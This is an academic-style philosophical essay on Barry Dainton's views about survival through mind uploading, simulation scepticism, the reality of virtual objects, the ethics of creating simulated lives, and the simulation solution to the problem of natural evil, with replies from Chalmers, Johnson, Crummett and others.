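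Gottlieb's *Persistence Without Personhood* (2021) argues that phenomenal continuity isn't enough for surviving as the same *person*, since something can be a subject of experience without being a person. The distinction fits this case well, because Dainton's account explains why you would dread the waking traveller's pain better than it explains what you would lose. If the traveller is going to be in pain, you have reason to dread it, because on that account the pain will be yours. But if you hope to finish a book or see your children grow up, it is little comfort that someone who has forgotten both will be the same subject.

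### The exchange with Chalmers

In his 2010 article, Chalmers treated continuity of consciousness as our best guide to survival, but he had some sympathy for two other views. On a further-fact view, whether you survive is a fact beyond the other facts about bodies and minds. On a deflationary view, there is no deep fact about survival. According to Chalmers, Dainton objected in 2012 that the continuity view conflicts with both. If continuity guarantees that you survive, no further fact is needed to settle whether you do, and there is a deep fact about survival, which deflationists deny.

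Chalmers replies that a guide can be the best we have without being infallible. This is logically right, but he is retreating from his earlier suggestion that once we know the facts about continuity, no question about identity remains open. He now says the matter is not so clear.

Chalmers describes a stream whose owner changes to show how a question could remain. Perhaps immaterial selves could replace one another while the experiences continue as before. This would be impossible if continuity by definition required a single owner, so Chalmers uses a neutral version, q-continuity, which leaves open who has the experiences. He models it on Parfit's q-memory, which is like memory except that the remembered experience may have been someone else's. Chalmers thinks we can conceive of q-continuity without identity. That is enough to make a further-fact view consistent, which is all he needs here,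 but it gives us no reason to think that owners ever do change. Dainton can answer that a self is a system of capacities for experience, so the self cannot change while the capacities and the stream stay the same.

Chalmers's point about C-continuity is more damaging. The definition depends on what would have happened if you had stayed awake. But an interruption might itself affect how many subjects there are, so that a stream of consciousness that would have had one subject has two. Two islands would be one if the sea were lower, but they are still two. Similarly, that there would have been one subject if you had stayed awake doesn't prove that the same subject exists before and after sleep.

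Dainton's best defence is that the capacities actually exist during the night. A glass is fragile while it sits in a cupboard, and we describe its fragility by saying what would happen if it fell. If C-continuity is likewise a test for capacities that last, the islands are a poor comparison. This defence works only if a self is a system of capacities, so it depends on the theory in the 2008 book as well as the definition. Chalmers presents his objection as a first reaction and allows that he may be wrong.

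Chalmers then sets out what he would believe on each of the two views. He uses "Edenic survival" to mean survival as our intuitions present it, with facts about identity that don't reduce to anything else. If there are such facts, someone could at least conceivably survive destructive uploading, though he is far from sure that the laws of nature allow it. He thinks gradual uploading would be at least as safe, and quite possibly safer.

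Chalmers is somewhat more sympathetic to the deflationary view. He leans towards an extreme version, on which we have no special reason to care about one kind of continuity rather than another. On this version, if we came to care about our uploads as we care about our future biological selves, uploading would be as good as ordinary survival. He suspects continuity seems important only because we take it as a sign of Edenic survival, so if we stop believing in Edenic survival, we lose that reason to care about it. He thinks something similar may apply to Dainton's account. Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, accepts that we never survive even from one moment to the next, and finds the idea "rather liberating and thrilling", but Chalmers finds it impossible to give up concern for his own future.

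Dainton would reply that our deepest concerns about survival follow experience, as the torture case suggests. Chalmers doesn't dispute that this shows what we care about, but it doesn't show that we are right to care about it, so this part of the challenge remains unanswered.

### Does the speed of replacement matter?

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that we could survive either kind of uploading. Chalmers reports their objection that destructive uploading could take a person from Australia to the United States without the person passing through the places in between, as objects must. He answers that a university can move to another town by decree, without doing so. Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading involves a similar jump when the computer assembles the data, but the version Chalmers describes has no such moment, because each new part joins a working brain.

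Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that we should judge the two procedures alike. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both produce exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then connect the procedures through an imaginary third one, in which a master switch replaces all the neurons at once:

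1. Scan-and-copy is equivalent to instantaneous replacement. Both transfer the brain's functions to new hardware some distance away, and it would be arbitrary to say that a person can survive a move of some microns but not of some metres.
2. Instantaneous replacement is equivalent to gradual replacement. They differ only in speed, and no particular speed could plausibly mark the line between life and death.
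3. Scan-and-copy is therefore equivalent to gradual replacement.

The second step speeds up the replacement. Replacing a whole brain takes about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, 100 days at 10,000 a second, and one day at a million a second. If the person survives the slow version but not the instantaneous one, then either some tiny increase in speed is fatal, or at intermediate speeds the result is partly the old person and partly a new one. Wiley and Koene reject both possibilities and conclude that people probably survive every version.

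Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed makes a difference even for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's parts over many years, you still have the same car, but if it replaces all of them in one day, you have a new one. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later states. A new part needs time to become established. As long as established parts are the main cause of the object's next state, the object continues to exist.

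He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which each new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is new in each unit, three parts are still settling in at any time once the process is under way, and the other 97% are established. In general, for an object with $N$ parts,

$$\text{established share} = 1 - \frac{kr}{N}$$

where $r$ is the number of parts replaced per unit of time and $k$ is the time a part takes to become established. At five parts per unit the share is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. If all the parts change at once, the share is zero, because the old brain contributes nothing to the next state. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases, but he doesn't think that makes the clear cases equivalent.

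The weak point in this model is the settling-in time. The artificial neurons work perfectly from the moment they take over, so it is unclear why they would need time to count as established. If they didn't, the speed of replacement would no longer matter, only the size of each step. Weber's argument against replacing everything at once would still stand.

For Dainton, the speed of uploading matters only if it breaks the stream of consciousness and removes the capacity for one. If the procedure takes a day, about 0.001% of the brain changes each second, which seems unlikely to break the stream. If it takes ten seconds, a tenth of the brain changes each second, and Chalmers grants that continuity is less secure when such large pieces change.

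This also gives Dainton a reason to reject the first step of Wiley and Koene's argument, because scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement differ in more than distance. While technicians are slicing a frozen brain and building its successor, neither could be conscious, whereas the master switch leaves no such gap. Dainton therefore does not need to name a maximum distance or speed to deny that anyone survives scan-and-copy.

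The master switch is a harder case for him. Whether you survive depends on whether your last biological experience flows into the first artificial one, and the new brain will report that it does whether or not this is true. Wiley and Koene suggest that a stream of consciousness might survive the switch as easily as it would survive a slow replacement, and they see no reason to believe in a difference that nobody could detect. The lack of a detectable difference is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that there is no difference. Most people think there is a fact about whether the artificial brain is conscious, even though nobody can detect this from the outside.

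The case of a brain that someone freezes whole and later revives is harder still. Chalmers finds it natural to compare the revival to waking from a long coma. The brain can't be conscious while frozen, but it could be if someone thawed and repaired it. If that counts as having the capacity for consciousness, Dainton has to explain why a stored brain scan, together with a machine ready to build a brain from it, doesn't have the capacity too. He could say that thawing revives an existing system while the machine creates a new one. But then he needs to explain what makes a physical system the same one over time, and the causal connections Weber describes are an obvious candidate.

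## Would a simulated world be real, and would it be wrong to make one?

The doubt Dainton raises resembles an old one in philosophy, but he thinks it is different enough to need its own name, simulation scepticism. The simulation sceptic says that, given certain assumptions about the future, our experience is quite likely to be simulated, even if the world is much as science describes it.

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes imagined that a malicious demon might be producing all his experiences, in which case the physical world might not exist. A simulation sceptic accepts that the physical world exists and that billions of people lived through 2002. Simulation scepticism comes from trusting what science tells us about brains, computers and our likely future, so it is less radical than Descartes's doubt and easier to investigate. No evidence could show whether the demon exists, but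 we can study whether humankind is likely to last and whether implants could control experience, and then revise our estimate of how likely we are to be simulated. Dainton also thinks simulation scepticism is a more serious threat. David Hume noted that Descartes's doubt is hard to refute but also hard to take seriously, whereas Dainton expects people to take simulation scepticism more seriously as the technology improves.

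Simulators would probably prefer some lives to others, so Dainton infers that people with especially interesting lives have more reason to think they are simulated. Descartes's demon, by contrast, threatens everyone equally. In the case where future people spread their trips over 5,000 years, only 2 × 10¹⁰ trips go to 2002. If one in 1,000 of those trips recreates a day in the life of one of that year's 1,000 most famous people, those lives contain 20 million simulated days and only 365,000 real ones. Someone who seems to be one of those people is then about 55 times more likely to be simulated than real, while the odds for everyone else barely change. Dainton remarks that if future political leaders reasoned like this, the effects might not be wholly beneficial.

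Dainton advises the rest of us to carry on much as before. If you are simulated, your worst mistakes might have had no real consequences, which you may find comforting, but the same would be true of your achievements and friendships. Since you can't be sure you are simulated, it would be wrong to ignore the consequences of what you do. Even knowing the exact probability that you are simulated would be useless unless you also knew what kind of simulation you were in and what its makers wanted.

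The economist Robin Hanson was more willing to guess. He reasoned that if bored simulators might end your world, you should care less about others, live more for today, take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around you happy. Dainton doubts that anyone could do all this at once, and jokes that trying would probably make you so obnoxious that it would hasten your end. The underlying problem is that we don't know the simulators' tastes, and a historian studying ordinary life in 2002, for example, would have little use for people who were always performing.

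### Are virtual tables real?

Dainton describes simulated experience as hallucinatory, but he qualifies this. The description fits solitary simulations, where the surroundings exist only in one subject's consciousness, as in a lasting and lifelike delusion. It fits less well when many subjects share a virtual world, because they can explore it together, disagree about what is there and discover who was wrong.

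Dainton describes shared virtual worlds using Immanuel Kant's terms. Something is empirically real if it belongs to the common world that observers can investigate and be mistaken about. It is transcendentally ideal if it does not exist independently of experience. A mountain in a shared virtual world is empirically real because anyone who goes to the right place will find it. It is also transcendentally ideal because it consists only of the experiences that people have of it or would have if they looked.

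In 2018, Dainton described a table in a computer-generated world as a collection of dispositions to produce certain patterns of experience in the world's inhabitants. On this account, the table still exists when the room is empty because the computer stores the information needed to produce those experiences for the next person who comes in. Dainton compared this to the view of George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that physical things exist only in relation to minds.

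Chalmers defends a stronger thesis in "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2005). He argues that if we live in a simulation, tables and chairs still exist, and we are wrong only about what they are ultimately made of. Discovering this would be like discovering that a solid table is mostly empty space. His argument doesn't require a second inhabitant, so a detailed enough simulation with one subject might also contain real tables. A drug-induced dream of 2002 would be different, because nothing would keep track of the table when the dreamer looked away.

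According to Chalmers, Dainton objected in a 2012 commentary that computation alone does not make a space. A computer can store the data for a table and the chair beside it anywhere in its memory, and could move either one's data without the simulation's inhabitants noticing. Dainton thinks a true space would require the underlying processes to have the right spatial arrangement. If they don't, people in the simulation are deeply mistaken about their world after all.

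Chalmers considers this the best way to resist his thesis. He agrees that we may have a primitive concept of space, which requires special spatial relations that a simulation might lack. But he doubts that our own world has them either. They might exist in the world that Isaac Newton described, but relativity and quantum mechanics cast doubt on them. In relativity, for example, the distance between two events depends on how the observer is moving. Yet we have not concluded that space doesn't exist. Chalmers thinks we now use the word "space" for whatever plays the role of space in our theories and in producing our experience, much as we use "red" for whatever makes things look red. In a simulation, computational relations could play that role.

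This reply shows that space need not be what we once imagined, but it doesn't show that playing the role of space is enough to be space. Dainton could accept everything physics has taught us about distance and still hold that spatial relations must connect the underlying things themselves. Chalmers acknowledges that there is more to say about the choice between the two concepts. Dainton's 2018 article suggests a middle position, that people in a shared, computer-generated world are right to believe they live in a world with tables in it, but that this world may not be physical in the way they suppose.

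### The ethics of making simulated lives

Simulated people have real experiences, whatever the nature of the objects around them, so how their makers treat them matters morally. Creating a world whose inhabitants felt only pointless torment would clearly be abhorrent. Ancestor-simulations are a harder case, because they would reproduce the happiness of history as well as its misery. Dainton thinks most people are glad to have existed, and asks whether it might even be immoral *not* to create such a simulation if one could.

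Some people would object that a real life is worth more than a simulated life that feels the same, so it is wrong to impose a simulated life on anyone. Dainton answers that a life of lesser value can still be worth living, and therefore worth creating. This reply works for people who would not otherwise exist, such as the natives of an ancestor-simulation, but it does not justify moving someone who already has a real life into a simulation against their will.

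Dainton also questions whether simulated lives are worth less. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you any experiences you wanted, and he thought few of us would plug in permanently. He was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. Dainton accepts this point but points out that the machine provides a passive, solitary life. In an active, communal simulation, people make their own decisions, and their friends have minds of their own. He sees no reason why "the undetectable absence of a material environment" should make such lives much less valuable.

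Users of Nozick's machine can't detect what they are missing either, so the fact that the absence is undetectable doesn't settle the matter. Dainton's case is stronger when he points to what active, communal lives contain. A promise made in a shared virtual world is a real promise, and breaking it lets down a real person. Nozick also complained that the machine would confine us to a man-made reality. This applies to shared simulations too, but it seems much less serious once the inhabitants have real company and make their own choices.

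Dainton takes the objection from deception more seriously. The makers of a simulation could tell the people in it the truth. But few of us believe we are simulated, so if we are, someone is deceiving us. Anyone who ran an ancestor-simulation would be deceiving billions of people without their consent, over thousands of subjective years. Future simulators might think the gift of existence outweighs this wrong, or they might decide not to run one.

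Dainton sees no wrong, however, in a brief and harmless delusion that people impose on themselves. The twenty-second-century office worker who believes for two days that she lives in the Napoleonic wars, for example, chose to be deceived. Moral scruples might therefore prevent soft ancestor-simulations while leaving hard simulations as common as ever.

Her consent excuses the deception only if the person who agreed to the trip is the same person who goes through it. On Dainton's account of survival they are the same person, but on many psychological accounts the person on the trip is someone new, who never agreed to it. People who hold such an account should find the trip much more troubling than Dainton does. Even on his account, she can't change her mind halfway through, because she doesn't remember that she is on a trip.

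### Natural evil as bad design

If whoever made our world acted wrongly, this might help with the problem of evil, one of the oldest in theology. Many believers think a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow people to do evil because free choice is valuable, but that doesn't explain natural evil, the suffering that disease and natural disasters cause. Dainton gives the example of childhood cancer, which kills around 80,000 children a year. Elephants rarely get cancer and have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have only one. An all-powerful God could presumably have given humans the same protection.

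In 2002, Dainton suggested briefly that if our world is virtual, an immoral future human who set its parameters may be to blame. The 2018 article develops this into what he calls the simulation solution. On this view, just as the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* video games chose to include violence, the designers of our world chose to include earthquakes. They chose freely and were neither all-knowing nor perfectly good, so natural evil is a kind of moral evil. God created only the basic level of reality, which contains far less suffering.

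Many believers will reply that computers cannot be conscious. Dainton points out that the makers could instead have used hard simulations or built an artificial physical world, perhaps a miniature one. In *If our reality is a video game* (2020), he adds that physicists have discussed creating new universes in a laboratory, which would expand into their own space and take up no room in ours. The solution would not work in the same way for a solitary simulation, because most of the apparent victims of disease would not exist and there would be little suffering to explain beyond the subject's own.

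Dainton also thinks religious conviction can change how likely a simulation seems. Someone who is certain that God exists, and who finds no better explanation of natural evil, can infer from that evil that our world is virtual, without estimating how many simulations our descendants will run. This person also has a reason to reconsider any doubts that computers can be conscious. The inference is only as strong as the belief in God and the case against other explanations, so it gives an atheist no reason to think we are simulated.

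A believer may worry that the solution undermines religion by turning scripture into fiction. Dainton replies that a simulation can be accurate, so the events of the Bible may also have happened at the basic level of reality. Philosophical arguments for a first cause do not depend on which level we inhabit, and God could reveal himself to simulated people too. Dainton concedes that scripture cannot be accurate about natural evils that the basic level lacks. This is a large exception for Christians, because in the Gospels Jesus spends much of his time healing the sick. If the basic level has no leprosy or blindness, those healings did not happen there.

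Dainton thinks a good God might let people create worlds like ours, since God already lets people do terrible things and most virtual worlds may be pleasant to live in. He also denies that our makers are greatly deceiving us if we are simulated, because we share our world with other people and it may closely resemble the original. He was less lenient in 2002, when he held anyone who ran an ancestor-simulation responsible for deceiving billions.

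### Must believers accept it?

The philosopher David Kyle Johnson discussed the solution before Dainton developed it, and regards it as an embarrassment for believers. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, addresses those who say they need not explain natural evil because they already know that God exists. Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III*, sets out three propositions that he thinks cannot all be true:

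1. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God exists.
2. God designed the physical universe and its laws.
3. Natural disasters are a direct result of those laws.

Johnson rejects the usual ways of reconciling them. For example, some believers say that disasters give us opportunities for compassion and courage. He replies that no aid worker has ever been thankful for a disaster, and that we would lock up anyone who caused earthquakes to create such opportunities.

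He nevertheless grants, for the sake of argument, that believers may know God exists. If you knew that your neighbour was incapable of murder, you could reasonably believe him innocent even if you couldn't explain the evidence against him. But science supports the third proposition, so a believer who knows the first must give up the second. Johnson concludes that God did not design our universe, and he thinks the most likely alternative is that it is a computer simulation. In part I of the same series, he says that this requires only that a simulation be more likely than alternatives such as a dream or an evil demon.

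Believers can use the example of the neighbour against Johnson. Someone who claims to know both that God exists and that God designed the universe can conclude that the three propositions are compatible in some way nobody has yet found. Johnson objects that if we allowed this move, no argument from contradiction could succeed. But he has already allowed believers to trust their knowledge over evidence they can't explain, so his argument works only against those who are more certain that God exists than that God designed this universe. Dainton agrees that many will dislike the conclusion at first, but thinks they may come to accept it if natural evil troubles them enough and they find the alternatives implausible.

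### Demons, the Fall and negligent angels

For centuries, believers have blamed natural evil on free creatures, usually demons or the first humans, whose disobedience in the Bible is known as the Fall. Dainton dismisses demons because science already explains earthquakes and disease. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, thinks this overlooks the best version of the view, in which demons corrupted the underlying order of nature, which then produced these evils through ordinary physical causes. He offers better reasons for blaming the programmers of a simulation instead.

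Crummett's argument against demons is that a struggle between good and evil spirits would be unlikely to produce laws as finely balanced for life as ours. Similarly, two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials, each wanting a different station, would be very unlikely to end up on a third station that neither wanted. Many believers also have religious reasons to doubt that such demons exist. In one prominent Jewish tradition, for example, Satan is a kind of prosecutor who works for God.

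Explaining suffering by the Fall has different problems. Animals were suffering for hundreds of millions of years before there were humans to sin, and it is hard to see how human sin could cause earthquakes. Explaining it by programmers avoids these problems, because they could have designed the whole world to work as it does. They may have been indifferent to us, or not have realised that we would be conscious. Crummett concludes only that this solution deserves to be taken seriously, and does not claim it is the best explanation overall.

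*The Omission Theodicy* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, in which free creatures failed to prevent natural evil but did not cause it. Perhaps God told angels to steer evolution away from pain and predation, and they abandoned the job. Or perhaps an advanced alien civilisation could have helped but decided that it would require too great a sacrifice. Neither story requires our world to be virtual or conflicts with the science of earthquakes.

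The paper raises two objections to the simulation solution. First, it casts doubt on the past and the future, even if simulated trees are real trees. Simulators interested in gunpowder might have started our world at its invention, and simulators studying the early twenty-first century might switch our world off in 2030. Chalmers has replied that the best way to give people detailed memories and records is to simulate the events that produced them, but this does not guarantee a future. Second, the solution weakens the doctrine that God created our universe, especially if there are many levels of simulation between us and God. Dainton can reply that God is still the ultimate creator, but this will not satisfy a believer who thinks God made this particular world with care.

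The paper also argues that negligence explains why suffering seems to fall on people regardless of what they deserve. Under a negligent government, who falls ill depends mostly on luck. This gives negligence an advantage over malicious demons as an explanation, but not over indifferent programmers, who would leave just as much to chance. The explanations involving angels or programmers also depend on the claim that their freedom is valuable enough to justify so much suffering among everyone else.

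Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues the opposite, that evil is evidence that we are *not* simulated. People have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, and Facal infers that a civilisation able to simulate us would probably care about simulated people too, and so would be unlikely to create a world with so much suffering. But a past trend is uncertain evidence about a distant civilisation, and a few careless simulators could create a great many worlds. The argument also has less force against the short trips that Dainton describes, since a civilisation that cared about every simulated being might still let adults choose to live through a bad day in 2002.
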